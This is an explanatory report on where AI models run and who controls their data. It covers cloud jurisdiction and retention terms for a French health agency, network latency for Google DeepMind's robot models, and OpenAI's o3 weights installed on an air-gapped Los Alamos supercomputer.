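Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is more worrying for a foreign government than the CLOUD Act. According to Richard, it lets American authorities collect foreigners' data from American cloud providers without a warrant, even from servers abroad. Authorities could use the CLOUD Act to investigate a patient's complaint only if it concerned a crime, whereas FISA is used to gather intelligence.

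Microsoft gave its fullest account of its safeguards at another sworn hearing, in May 2026. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said that the company had never disclosed a French public-sector customer's data to any foreign authority (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). She said that American and European lawyers examine each demand, that Microsoft forwards it to the customer, and that the company's contracts commit it to challenging CLOUD Act and FISA demands in court. She added that Microsoft does not give governments its customers' encryption keys or general access to their data.

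This record is reassuring about ordinary criminal cases, but outsiders can't easily check what happens in intelligence cases. Google's representative told the same hearing that American law prevents the company from giving details of FISA demands. Its transparency report gives only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500, and its French staff know nothing more precise. AWS's representative said that no demand, secret or not, had led it to give the American government data belonging to a company or government outside the United States. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the hearing, remarked on how much the companies' answers differed.

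European governments claim some of the same powers. De Bilbao pointed to the EU's e-evidence regulation of 2023, which lets authorities in one member state order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever it is stored. Richard's report cites laws in China and India that can compel companies to hand over data. If the complaints were moved to a Chinese host, the Chinese government could ask for them instead of the US government.

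How much this matters depends on the data. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, told the Senate that public bodies hold a lot of data that is of little interest to foreign powers. A minister's or soldier's health records might need protection from American intelligence, but a town's swimming timetable does not.

### What regional storage and processing cover

Vendors sell storage and processing in a chosen region, sometimes separately. OpenAI lets new ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers choose where it stores their conversations and uploaded files. Processing in the same region is a separate feature, offered to eligible customers in fewer regions, so a customer that chooses only European storage may still have its prompts processed elsewhere. On the API, approved customers can create a project in a chosen region. OpenAI then handles the project's requests there and does not store the prompts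 or answers.

A French agency has fewer options if it buys directly from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Data residency* lists two options for where the company's own API processes a request, "global" and "us". The default, "global", allows processing anywhere Anthropic has capacity, while "us" guarantees processing in the United States and costs 10% more. Anthropic stores data only in the United States.

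The agency can get European processing for Claude by buying through AWS, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* says that these partners offer regional storage and processing in Europe and in countries such as Canada, Japan, India and Australia. But the agency has to choose its settings carefully. AWS's *Regional availability by models* explains that Bedrock, its AI service, can keep a request in one location, route it within a wider area such as the EU, or route it anywhere in the world. A customer in Sydney can choose between routing within Australia and routing across Asia Pacific, and the two settings differ only by a short prefix in the model's name. Global routing is also cheaper for some models.

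In 2025 Microsoft completed its "EU Data Boundary", which is meant to keep European customers' data stored and processed in the EU and European Free Trade Association countries, such as Switzerland and Norway. It may help the agency comply with European data protection rules, but it didn't change Carniaux's answer, because Microsoft still controls the machines.

### Zero retention and customer-held keys

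Zero retention limits what a court can obtain, since the host can't hand over text it no longer has. But under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep a zero-retention customer's prompts and answers for up to two years if its safety systems flag them. It can also keep data where the law requires. Some features need storage to work. If the agency sends complaints in large batches for overnight processing, Anthropic keeps them for 29 days.

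Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because it is legally required to report such material. It can also withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for a specific model, after written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its filters flag.

Customer-held encryption keys protect whatever data the host does store. Meinhardt and colleagues describe a Microsoft product that lets customers keep their keys outside Microsoft's cloud and revoke access at any time, after which Microsoft can't read the stored data. If an American court then demanded the complaints, Microsoft could hand over only encrypted files. OpenAI is developing a similar option for logs kept on its machines.

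Encryption keys protect data much less while the model is working. An ordinary language model can't summarise an encrypted complaint, so the host's machines have to decrypt it first, which puts the text in the memory of a computer the host controls. Sealed hardware can make it hard for the host's staff to read that memory. AWS told the French parliament that its Nitro security system prevents its own operators from reaching customers' data, and that a company can only hand over data it is technically able to access. A buyer still has to trust the company that designed the system and updates it.

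### How Fable 5 took away a privacy option

A vendor can also withdraw zero retention from a whole class of models. Anthropic did this with a 30-day retention rule that took effect on June 9, 2026, the day it released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic rejects requests to Fable 5 from organisations that haven't switched retention on. On Bedrock, AWS at first required customers to accept a setting called "provider data share" before using the model, but AWS now keeps the data itself.

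If the French agency bought directly from Anthropic and used an older Claude model with zero retention, Anthropic would normally keep none of the agency's complaints. If the agency used Fable 5 instead, Anthropic would keep each complaint in the United States for 30 days, and an American court could order Anthropic to preserve them for longer. Anthropic explicitly exempts data that it is "legally required to maintain" from the 30-day deletion.

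Anthropic gives serious reasons for the rule: misuse spread over many accounts, and criminals who steal a business customer's login details and use its account for attacks. The customer benefits if someone notices the theft. But a court can also demand the logs Anthropic uses to find the thief, and Anthropic can't avoid this unless someone else holds the data.

OpenAI saw a commercial opening and announced in August 2026 that it would keep offering zero retention on its most advanced models. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's logging requirement. Anthropic later announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its version of customer-held logs, after consulting more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Competition and pressure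 from big customers probably both helped bring about this change. A small country's health agency would have had much less influence on its own.

In late November 2026, the 30-day rule still applied by default to Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2. Eligible customers can temporarily use these models with zero retention for their own internal applications until the new safeguards are ready for them, though Anthropic can change or withdraw this arrangement. It planned to introduce the safeguards in phases from the autumn. Summarising complaints for the agency's staff would probably count as internal use. A company that sells a complaints service built on Claude would need separate terms.

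An agency that doesn't qualify can split its work between two models. Anthropic lets a customer with zero retention turn on 30-day storage for a single workspace, a separate area of its account. The agency could use Fable 5.2 there for published research and send the complaints to Claude Opus 5.5, which is not on Anthropic's list of models that require retention. It would keep its privacy terms but couldn't use the strongest model for its most sensitive work.

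### Clouds that a local company runs

None of these products changes who owns the host. According to a Stanford HAI study by Meinhardt and colleagues, Microsoft and AWS promise to fight any order to suspend their European services and to pay compensation if they disclose data in breach of the GDPR. The researchers interpret these promises as an admission that American jurisdiction still applies. That is a fair reading, since a company outside that jurisdiction would not need to make them.

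American cloud companies address the legal problem by licensing their technology to local operators. In France, Thales, a defence company, controls S3NS, which uses Google's cloud technology. Google told parliament that it has an observer's seat at S3NS but no vote or veto. Orange and Capgemini own a similar company, Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology on machines that are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. If neither Google nor Microsoft has possession or control of the data, an American court can demand much less from them.

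S3NS received SecNumCloud status in December 2025. ANSSI awards it to cloud services that meet its security standards and protect data from foreign laws. Certified services cost about 25–40% more than uncertified ones from the same provider, according to Richard, citing France's national audit office. Partly for this reason, the Senate's law committee narrowed a bill that would have required protection from foreign laws for all public data in the cloud. Its version covered only sensitive data, exempted towns with fewer than 30,000 people and would not take effect until 2030.

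AWS owns its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026, through German subsidiaries. Only staff in the EU run it, and AWS says it could keep working if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. But because AWS owns it, Meinhardt and colleagues think it gives weaker protection from American law than the partner-run clouds.

Even a French-run cloud protects the complaints only if the model runs there too. If the agency stores its files with S3NS but its software sends each complaint to GPT-6.2 Astra on OpenAI's machines, the text leaves the protected cloud, and OpenAI's retention terms and American law apply to the copy OpenAI receives. S3NS's certificate covers infrastructure, platforms and containers (packages for running software), but not ready-made applications. The agency could run an open-weight model on these certified services, but it would need the developer's agreement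 to run a closed one there.

OpenAI also offers to help governments build data centres in their own countries that can run its models, which can keep both data storage and processing there. But OpenAI would still supply and control the model, and Meinhardt and colleagues warn that such partnerships could tie countries to American interests.

### What a weight holder gains

The table shows how far each option deals with the four problems.

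| Option | Where the data is stored | Where the model processes it | How long the host keeps it | Whose courts can demand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional storage | Solved | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| Regional processing | Not solved | Solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| Zero retention | Mostly solved, as little remains to store | Not solved | Solved, with exceptions | Partly solved, as the host has little to hand over |
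| Customer-held keys | Not solved | Not solved | Partly solved, as the customer can revoke the key | Partly solved for stored data |
| Cloud run by a local company | Solved | Solved if the model runs there | Depends on the contract | Mostly solved |
| Own copy of the weights, on a foreign company's cloud | Solved if the customer chooses the region | Solved if the customer chooses the region | Mostly solved | Not solved without further protection |
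| Own copy of the weights, on own machines | Solved | Solved | Solved | Mostly solved |

If the French agency runs an open-weight model in its own building, no vendor receives the complaints. The agency decides whether to log them and when to delete them, and no AI company can impose a 30-day rule. A French court could still order the agency to preserve its records, but the agency could contest that order itself, unlike the API customers whose data OpenAI had to keep because of somebody else's lawsuit.

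The gain is especially large with Chinese models, which include many of the best open-weight ones. Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services, at home and abroad. An agency that used such a model through its developer's API would send every complaint to a company bound by that law. It could avoid this by running a downloaded copy on its own machines, although it would still have to test the model for hidden behaviour.

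If the agency rented the machines from an American company, the legal problem would return. The agency would still choose the model and the region, and the cloud company would have no need to keep a separate log of prompts for the model's developer. But any complaints on the rented disks would be in the cloud company's possession, and the CLOUD Act doesn't distinguish between a customer's own model and a vendor's. Customers can't avoid this problem with Microsoft's licensed MAI weights, since they may run them only in Azure.

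The agency could reduce the risk by encrypting the disks with keys it keeps elsewhere, storing as little data as possible, and processing it on sealed hardware. It could also move its copy of the model to S3NS or a wholly European cloud company. A customer of a closed model can't do that unless the developer agrees to run the model there.

Keeping all data at home can also be dangerous. An AWS representative told the Assemblée nationale that after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the company helped the Ukrainian government move more than 10 petabytes of data from 42 public authorities out of reach of Russian strikes. Microsoft said it had moved Ukrainian data and critical services to data centres elsewhere in Europe. For Ukraine, losing the data was plainly a greater risk than a foreign court demanding it. A government that holds a model's weights can prepare for both risks by storing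 an encrypted copy of its data and the model in a friendly country and keeping the encryption keys at home.

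## Latency and lost connections: Google's robot models

The location of a host's machines affects how fast the model answers, as well as whose courts can demand the data. Latency is the time between sending a request and getting a usable answer. An official waiting for a summary of a patient's complaint won't notice an extra tenth of a second, but the same delay might make a robot miss a moving object. Google DeepMind has built one version of its robot models that keeps most of the model in a data centre, and another that runs entirely on the robot.

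### Where the time goes

The delay of a hosted request has four main parts:

T = T_network + T_queue + T_input + n × T_token

T_network is the time the request and answer spend travelling. T_queue is the wait for a free chip, and T_input is the time the model takes to read the prompt, including any images. The model then produces n tokens one at a time, each taking T_token.

The speed of light sets a minimum travel time. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, so a signal takes 50 ms to reach a data centre 10,000 km away and another 50 ms to return. For a data centre 500 km away, the round trip takes only 5 ms. Real connections are slower, because cables rarely run straight and routers and wireless links add their own delays. Opening a new encrypted connection usually takes two more round trips, so software that calls a distant model should keep its connection open.

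Suppose a host 10,000 km away takes 20 ms to find a free chip, 200 ms to read the prompt and 20 ms to produce each token. The importance of distance then depends on the job:

| Job | Tokens produced | Total time | Share due to distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correction to a robot's movement | 5 | 0.42 s | 24% |
| First sentence of a spoken reply | 20 | 0.72 s | 14% |
| 200 short requests, one after another | 5 each | 84 s | 24% |
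| Long reasoning before an answer | 5,000 | 100 s | 0.1% |

A closer data centre would make almost no difference to a ministry that has a model reason at length about a budget, but it could save an AI agent nearly 20 seconds over 200 short requests made in a row. People talking to each other usually reply within a few tenths of a second, so even an extra 100 ms can make a spoken conversation feel slower.

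Distance to the server also matters more as models get faster. Google DeepMind's technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes cutting a cloud model's response time from seconds to under 160 ms. An extra 100 ms of network delay would add 5% to a two-second wait but more than 60% to a 160 ms wait.

### How delay makes a robot miss

Gemini Robotics is a vision-language-action model, meaning that it turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such models usually produce movements in batches, called action chunks, so that the robot can keep moving until the next batch arrives.

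In the simplest arrangement, the robot finishes a chunk and then stops until it receives another. *vla.cpp* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting speed, in actions per second:

f = S / (L + SΔt)

S is the number of actions in a chunk, Δt is the time each action takes, and L is the round-trip delay. In the experiment, a robot arm picked up a cup using chunks of 25 actions at 0.05 seconds each. With a delay of 0.11 seconds, the formula gives 18.4 actions per second, and the arm reached 17.7. With a delay of 3.65 seconds, the formula gives 5.1, and the arm reached 5.0. Adding 0.1 seconds of travel time to the shorter delay would lower the predicted speed to 17.1, a loss of about 7%, which hardly matters when the cup is stationary.

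Delays reduce success much more when objects are moving. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added artificial delays to a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, an open-weight model from the company Physical Intelligence. When the arm had to put a bowl on a plate moving at 10 cm a second, a delay of 100 ms cut its success rate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Picking up a moving bowl was easier, and the same delay cut success only from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were almost still, even 200 ms changed the results by only a few percentage points.

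Delay caused these failures in two ways. First, the model worked from old images. The plate moved 2 cm in 200 ms, and the bowl had to land within about 3 cm of the plate's centre. Second, the arm kept stopping to wait for instructions. In a task where it dropped a package into a moving basket, a 200 ms delay reduced its average approach speed by 34%, so it fell behind.

A robot can avoid the pauses by requesting its next chunk before it has finished the current one. This raised success in the basket task from 48.5% to 81.5% at the same 200 ms delay. It didn't reliably restore success in the bowl-and-plate task, because the model was still acting on old images. The models had learned from demonstrations with stationary objects, so one trained to anticipate movement might do better.

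### A large model in the cloud and a small one on the robot

In Google DeepMind's 2025 design, the robot sends camera images and an instruction to a large model in the cloud, called the backbone. Google made the backbone by distillation, training it to imitate a larger Gemini model specialised in reasoning about physical space. A small decoder on the robot's own computer then turns the backbone's output into movements and compensates for some of the delay.

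The system takes about 250 ms to turn camera images into an action chunk. Each chunk contains several actions, so the robot can still carry out 50 actions a second, which makes its movement smooth. But it performs about 12 actions in the time the system needs to turn one set of images into a new chunk. If someone moves a cup, the robot may keep reaching for the old position for a quarter of a second or more.

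Google DeepMind tested Gemini Robotics on 20 tasks, such as folding trousers and stacking measuring cups, against two models running on a workstation near the robot. One was a version of π0 (the open-weight predecessor of π0.5) that Google had retrained on its own robot data. Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of the tasks. It was also the only model to succeed at all on some of the hardest, including wrapping a wire around a pair of headphones. Google was testing its own product, but the other two models had the same training data and ran closer to the robot. For tasks like these, where objects mostly stay still until the robot touches them, a better model seems worth the delay.

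Splitting a model between a server and a robot can be slow. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to estimate what would happen if a server ran most of π0 and the robot ran the part that produces actions. Sending the server's intermediate results to the robot would take about 44 ms over fast WiFi and 258 ms over 5G. The split would usually be slower than running all of π0 on the robot, and always slower than running all of it on the server. A design that sends less data would do better. Google also had a reason to split its model that doesn't apply to π0, since a model as large as Google's backbone may not fit on a robot.

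### The whole model on the robot

In June 2025 Google DeepMind released a smaller model that runs without a network (Parada, 2025, *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices*). The company compared it with the cloud version on seven new tasks, including zipping a lunch box and pouring salad dressing, after training each model on fewer than 100 examples. The cloud version succeeded 80% of the time and the on-device version about 68%. At those rates, a factory that switched to the local model would see about 32 failures per 100 attempts instead of 20, or 60% more.

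The gap was smaller in some other tests. When Google changed the surroundings, the instructions or the movements required, the cloud version's success rates ranged from about 60% to 75% and the local version's from about 52% to 74%. The previous best local model scored only 11% to 36%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the local version's smaller size, so moving it to a data centre would not close the gap.

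Google's next large model, released in autumn 2025, did better than On-Device on three types of robot. The technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) warns that the comparison was uneven, because On-Device was older and had less training data. The new system also separated planning from movement. To pack a suitcase for London, for example, a planning model would check the weather forecast, choose the clothes and pass each step to an action model. A planner can usually wait longer than an action model, but Google found that models often took so long to judge whether a step had succeeded that the answer was out of date.

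According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the family now has three models. Gemini Robotics 2 can control a whole humanoid, Gemini Robotics ER 2 does the planning, and Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 runs locally. All three came out on July 30, 2026, but the local model uses technology from the previous generation, 1.5. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), describes it as competitive with larger models on tasks similar to those it was trained on. It is weaker on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints.

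On-Device 2 is still a big improvement on its predecessor. Google trained both versions to control two robots that neither had seen before. After training, the success rate was 53.3% for the new version and 6.7% for the old one on the first robot, and 75.6% for the new version and 33.3% for the old one on the second. Google's larger models are improving too. On November 10 the company introduced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) describes as Google's most capable vision-language-action model.

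On-Device 2 lets a robot work without a network connection, but a developer needs Google's permission to use it, since only "trusted testers" can get it. The weights of π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2 are public, so a developer can run those models without asking.

Another option is to keep a small model on the robot and call a larger one on a server only when needed. In *VLA Handover* (2026), software monitors the small model and switches control to the server when it predicts a failure. Raising the delay from 0.1 to 1 second lengthened the average task by 3.6 to 5 seconds under constant server control, but by less than 1.2 seconds with handover. However, on one of three groups of simulated tasks, the success rate with handover was 4.3 to 11 percentage points lower than under constant server control.

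### When the connection drops

A boat travelling at 10 metres a second moves 2.5 metres during a 250 ms delay, and its software can allow for that. If the connection fails for an hour, the boat could drift, or travel 36 km without new instructions.

In August 2025, a worldwide outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, left two dozen unmanned US Navy boats adrift off California and stopped a test for almost an hour, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Marine Link, *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). In tests that April, Starlink had also struggled with the amount of data needed to control several vehicles at once. The boats in the August test lost contact with their operators, not with a hosted AI model, but a boat that depended on a hosted model for its decisions would have been stranded too.

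The owner of a network can also cut the connection deliberately. Reuters reported that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops as they tried to retake territory. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues that Starlink is still worth the risk because it is cheap and available almost everywhere. His argument is reasonable for a boat that can drift safely for an hour, but much less so for a drone in the air.

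Action chunks give a robot little protection from an outage. In the cup experiment, each chunk held 1.25 seconds of movement for the arm. When the actions run out, the arm can hold still, but a humanoid in the middle of a step might fall over. The robot therefore needs local software that can bring it to a safe state.

This matters especially when people are nearby. Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect someone coming too close and stop the robot, but Google offers it through AI Studio, an online service. A robot using ER 2 this way would lose that protection if its connection dropped. The card for On-Device 2 recommends several layers of safety, including separate collision-avoidance controllers and hardware safety mechanisms, which can keep working without a network.

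### What dedicated capacity can fix

Dedicated capacity mainly reduces queueing. On shared machines, occasional requests can take much longer than average. If one request in 100 takes half a second, a robot that makes five requests a second will face that delay about every 20 seconds. Dedicated machines make these waits rarer, although a customer with many robots can still create a queue. Software can then decide which robot goes first. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) describes earlier work that gives priority to robots with the fewest actions left.

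Wen and colleagues compared four ways of running π0.5 for the bowl-and-plate task, with the plate moving at 7.5 cm a second. They measured the speed of the chips, assumed typical network delays and simulated the robot. The table shows the best result they found for each way of running the model.

| Where the model runs | Delay | Requests allowed per second | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the robot | 72.8 ms | No set limit | 84.5% |
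| Dedicated server nearby, over WiFi | 37.8 ms | 20 | 95.0% |
| Shared server, over 5G | 42.9 ms | 5 | 82.0% |
| Distant data centre | 217.9 ms | No set limit | 41.5% |

The shared server was only about 5 ms slower than the dedicated one, so its lower success rate probably came mostly from the limit of five requests a second. Reserving more capacity would raise that limit. The nearby dedicated server beat the robot's own chip because its faster processor more than made up for the WiFi delay. A vendor that put reserved machines in or near a factory could therefore solve most of the latency problem without giving the customer the weights.

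Reserving machines in a distant data centre would help much less. The distant server in the table had no set limit on requests and still failed more than half the time. In one of Jiang and colleagues' estimates, a request over a 4G phone network to a distant data centre takes 273 ms. About 250 ms of that is basic network delay, and sending the data takes 20 ms. The model's own computation takes the other 3 ms, which is the most a faster chip could save.

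Dedicated capacity is also useless while the connection is down, unless the machines are on the customer's side of the break. Google's on-site Gemini server could keep answering local requests through a short outage, but it can run for only 30 minutes without contact with Google, so an outage as long as the Navy's would stop it. Some laboratories are permanently disconnected and need a model that never has to contact its vendor.

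### When the weights don't fit

Holding the weights removes the need for a distant host only if the customer has a suitable computer on site. Jetson Thor, NVIDIA's computer for robots, has up to 128 GB of memory. Jiang and colleagues considered a hypothetical robot model with 81 billion parameters, which would need about 163 GB at two bytes per parameter. Even the compressed version of Inkling needs nearly five times as much memory as Thor has.

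A model that fits in a chip's memory may still run too slowly to control a robot. Jiang and colleagues treat 10 times a second as the minimum for real-time control. They estimate that Thor could run a 17-billion-parameter robot model only about twice a second, while a B100, a data-centre chip, could run it about 40 times a second. Thor could run the much smaller π0 about 19 times a second.

A ship or factory has room for a server and could run a large open-weight model over its own local network. That network could still fail, but the owner could repair it or install a backup without waiting for a satellite company. A small drone doesn't have the space or power for such a server. Its developer could use the large model's weights to train a smaller one by distillation, as Google did for its backbone, but the drone would then be limited to the smaller model's abilities.

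## Air-gapped use: OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, deliberately keeps some of its computers on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks. The laboratory could use an OpenAI model there only if someone brought the model in, and OpenAI did so in May 2025.

### Why some networks have no outside connection

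An air gap protects secrets because hackers can't reach the computers over the internet, and careless employees or malicious programs can't use it to send files out. Owners of power stations and chemical plants also isolate some control systems to keep intruders from opening a valve or stopping a pump. The protection isn't complete. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant after probably crossing the air gap on a USB stick. But an attacker has to get a person or an object into the building, which is much harder than sending an email.

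A Los Alamos physicist couldn't use a hosted model to summarise a secret report on ageing plutonium, because the classified network has no connection to the vendor's machines. Adding a connection just for encrypted requests wouldn't solve the problem, because the vendor would still have to decrypt them on computers that the government hasn't approved for secrets.

An air-gapped network can still span long distances. The scientists who use the OpenAI model at Los Alamos include staff of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, more than 1,000 km away in California. They send requests from their desktop computers, much as anyone else uses a chatbot. An API works on such a network as long as the machine running the model is also on that network.

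### How o3 reached Los Alamos

OpenAI announced the agreement on January 30, 2025, in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025). It promised to work with Microsoft to put "o1 or another o-series model," one of its reasoning models, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) presented the deal as part of OpenAI's effort to work with the Trump administration.

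In May, an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, whose reporter visited in January 2026. OpenAI had released o3 to the public only in April. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) also names o3 in its August 28 announcement, but the version published by NNSA (2025), the federal agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile, refers only to "o-series" models.

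Accounts differ slightly on when Venado joined the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), first published on May 8, describes the move as under way and planned from the start. The August announcement places it "earlier this year", while Vox dates it to August, so it was complete by late August at the latest. For some time before that, scientists had used o3 on Venado for many kinds of unclassified research.

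The Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories share the machine. Their staff study how plutonium ages and work on safeguards against biological threats. The acting head of NNSA also mentioned analysing diagnostic data and designing experiments. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the laboratories rely on simulations and on records of more than 1,000 earlier tests. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, told Vox that AI might also help scientists develop an explosive that doesn't go off when dropped.

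Demand was high from the start. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," said Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high performance computing. But moving Venado to the classified network cut off several unclassified projects that had been running on it. Partly for this reason, the laboratory has ordered two new supercomputers, one for weapons work and one for open science.

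### Having a copy without the usual rights

The laboratory can run o3 on secret data without sending any of it to OpenAI. It would need separate permissions to study the model's internals, change its weights, copy them to another machine or keep them after the agreement ends. OpenAI and the laboratory did not mention any of these permissions in their announcements.

If o3 repeatedly misread the records of one type of nuclear test, staff with permission to study the model could examine its activations to find out why. With permission to change it, they could fine-tune it on corrected records. Without either permission, they could only write better prompts or ask OpenAI for help. Vox describes the old test results as training data for AI but doesn't report that anyone used them to train o3. The laboratory also uses other AI tools.

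With the right to make copies, the laboratory could have installed a second copy of o3 on an unclassified machine, which might have let the projects that lost access to Venado continue. Those projects could also have used OpenAI's hosted models, which the national laboratories already use for hundreds of applications, but their results might have changed if OpenAI changed the model.

Laboratory staff may be able to do things that the contract forbids. Venado is the laboratory's machine, and its administrators could probably read and copy the weights if they were stored on it as an ordinary file. OpenAI could have prevented this by encrypting the weights or running them in sealed hardware, but it hasn't described how it protects them after delivery. The armed escort suggests that OpenAI doesn't regard the weights as the laboratory's property to share.

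OpenAI also kept some influence over how the laboratories use the model. For work on nuclear security, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. It didn't say who has the final decision when a laboratory and OpenAI disagree. A government that wanted an unrestricted copy would need a contract that gives it that decision and the right to keep the weights.

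### What a disconnected copy lacks

An air gap also prevents the vendor from monitoring use. On its hosted service, OpenAI can compare requests from many accounts to detect misuse. It can't do this at Los Alamos, where the laboratory has to keep and check its own logs. This loss probably matters little for ordinary crime, since every user of the classified network has a security clearance and works for a known employer. The remaining danger is misuse by an insider, and the laboratory's security staff can judge better than OpenAI which questions are suspicious for a particular physicist.

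Safeguards also become harder to update. If researchers found a new jailbreak for o3, OpenAI could adjust the filters on its hosted service the same day. At Los Alamos, someone would have to carry in a new filter, and the laboratory would have to approve and install it. The safety training in o3's weights would keep working, with the same weaknesses.

OpenAI kept more of this control when it agreed to supply the Defense Department's classified networks in February 2026. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) limits the deal to the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety system and updates the classifiers that check how the department uses the models. Cleared OpenAI engineers work with the department. OpenAI refuses to install models on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone, because they might then control autonomous weapons. A classified customer can therefore use a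 leading model without holding its weights, if the vendor can run an approved service on the customer's network.

The Los Alamos copy of o3 also can't use outside tools, such as the web search in the public version, although staff could connect it to documents and software on their own network. Its training data ends in 2024, so it has no information about later research unless someone supplies it.

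*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports an American official's estimate that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could produce as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the difference to missing tools in GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which had no API, no way to build agents and no connection to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, and GenAI.mil isn't air-gapped, but it suggests that an agency could install an excellent model and get little from it unless its engineers also build the software around it.

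### How far o3 has fallen behind

An air-gapped copy of a model stays the same until someone brings in another, whereas a vendor can replace a hosted model overnight. The table counts OpenAI's numbered releases since o3 reached Los Alamos, excluding specialised and smaller versions.

| Date | Newest OpenAI release | Numbered releases since o3 | Months since delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 0 | 0 |
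| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 1 | 3 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 2 | 6 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 3 | 7 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6, in preview | At least 6 | 14 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | At least 9 | 18 |

By December 2026, 19 months after o3's delivery, OpenAI had released two newer main generations, GPT-5 and GPT-6. GPT-5 had already replaced o3 as OpenAI's newest reasoning model three weeks before the laboratory announced o3 on August 28, 2025. Version numbers are a crude measure of progress, since OpenAI chooses the names and some releases improve much more than others. But models have improved quickly throughout this period, especially at programming. Grider told Vox that he hoped AI would get the laboratory out of the business of writing code, and replacing o3 would probably help most with that work.

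Neither OpenAI nor Los Alamos has announced a newer OpenAI model on Venado. There may still be one, since the laboratory has no duty to disclose what it installs on a classified machine.

The delay before a model arrives is only part of the problem. If a new model takes D months to reach a network and the network gets a replacement every R months, the average age of the model in use is:

average age = D + R/2

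If a lab receives each model one month after its release and gets a new one every six months, the model it uses is on average four months past release. If it gets a new one every two years, the average is 13 months. OpenAI made its first delivery, o3, about a month after releasing the model, but Los Alamos would have needed regular deliveries to stay close to the newest model.

Keeping an old model has some advantages for nuclear work. A team can spend months learning where o3 makes mistakes without the model changing in the meantime. The team can also repeat an analysis years later with the same weights. A sensible laboratory might keep o3 for established procedures and add a newer model for everything else, if its agreement allowed both.

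In September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the department had been wrong to rely on a single model on its classified systems, because the model's developer might fall behind the leaders. He said that soldiers using Maven, a military system made by Palantir, now had newer versions of ChatGPT as well as xAI's Grok, which was faster. Different models can suit different jobs, so an agency that accepts one vendor's sealed copy may want a second from another.

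### New hardware takes time too

The laboratory also has to replace its computers. Supercomputers there used to last five or six years and now last three to five, and each can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Venado has 2,560 chips that combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator. The laboratory lists 96 GB of accelerator memory per chip for this generation, which gives Venado about 246 TB in total. That is more than enough to run many copies of a large model, but the chips are two generations old.

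Mission, the new supercomputer for weapons work, will replace the older Crossroads, not Venado. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) describes a section named Starlight, built to run leading AI models and agents. Its 72 accelerators have 280 GB of memory each and can share it, for a total of about 20 TB, ten times the minimum for the full version of Inkling. The laboratory expects the new generation of chips to produce answers 10 to 15 times as fast as Venado's. Another section, Sandstone, can train models with more than 500 billion parameters, so the laboratory will have the hardware to alter large models if it gets the rights to do so.

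The June schedule put Starlight's delivery in November 2026 and Mission's start on classified production work in March 2028, 16 months later. OpenAI made at least nine numbered releases in the 16 months from August 2025 to November 2026. At that pace, a model chosen when Starlight arrived could fall another nine releases behind before scientists use it for routine secret work. The laboratory would do better to choose the model as late as possible and agree in advance on how to replace it.

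### Three ways to run a model behind an air gap

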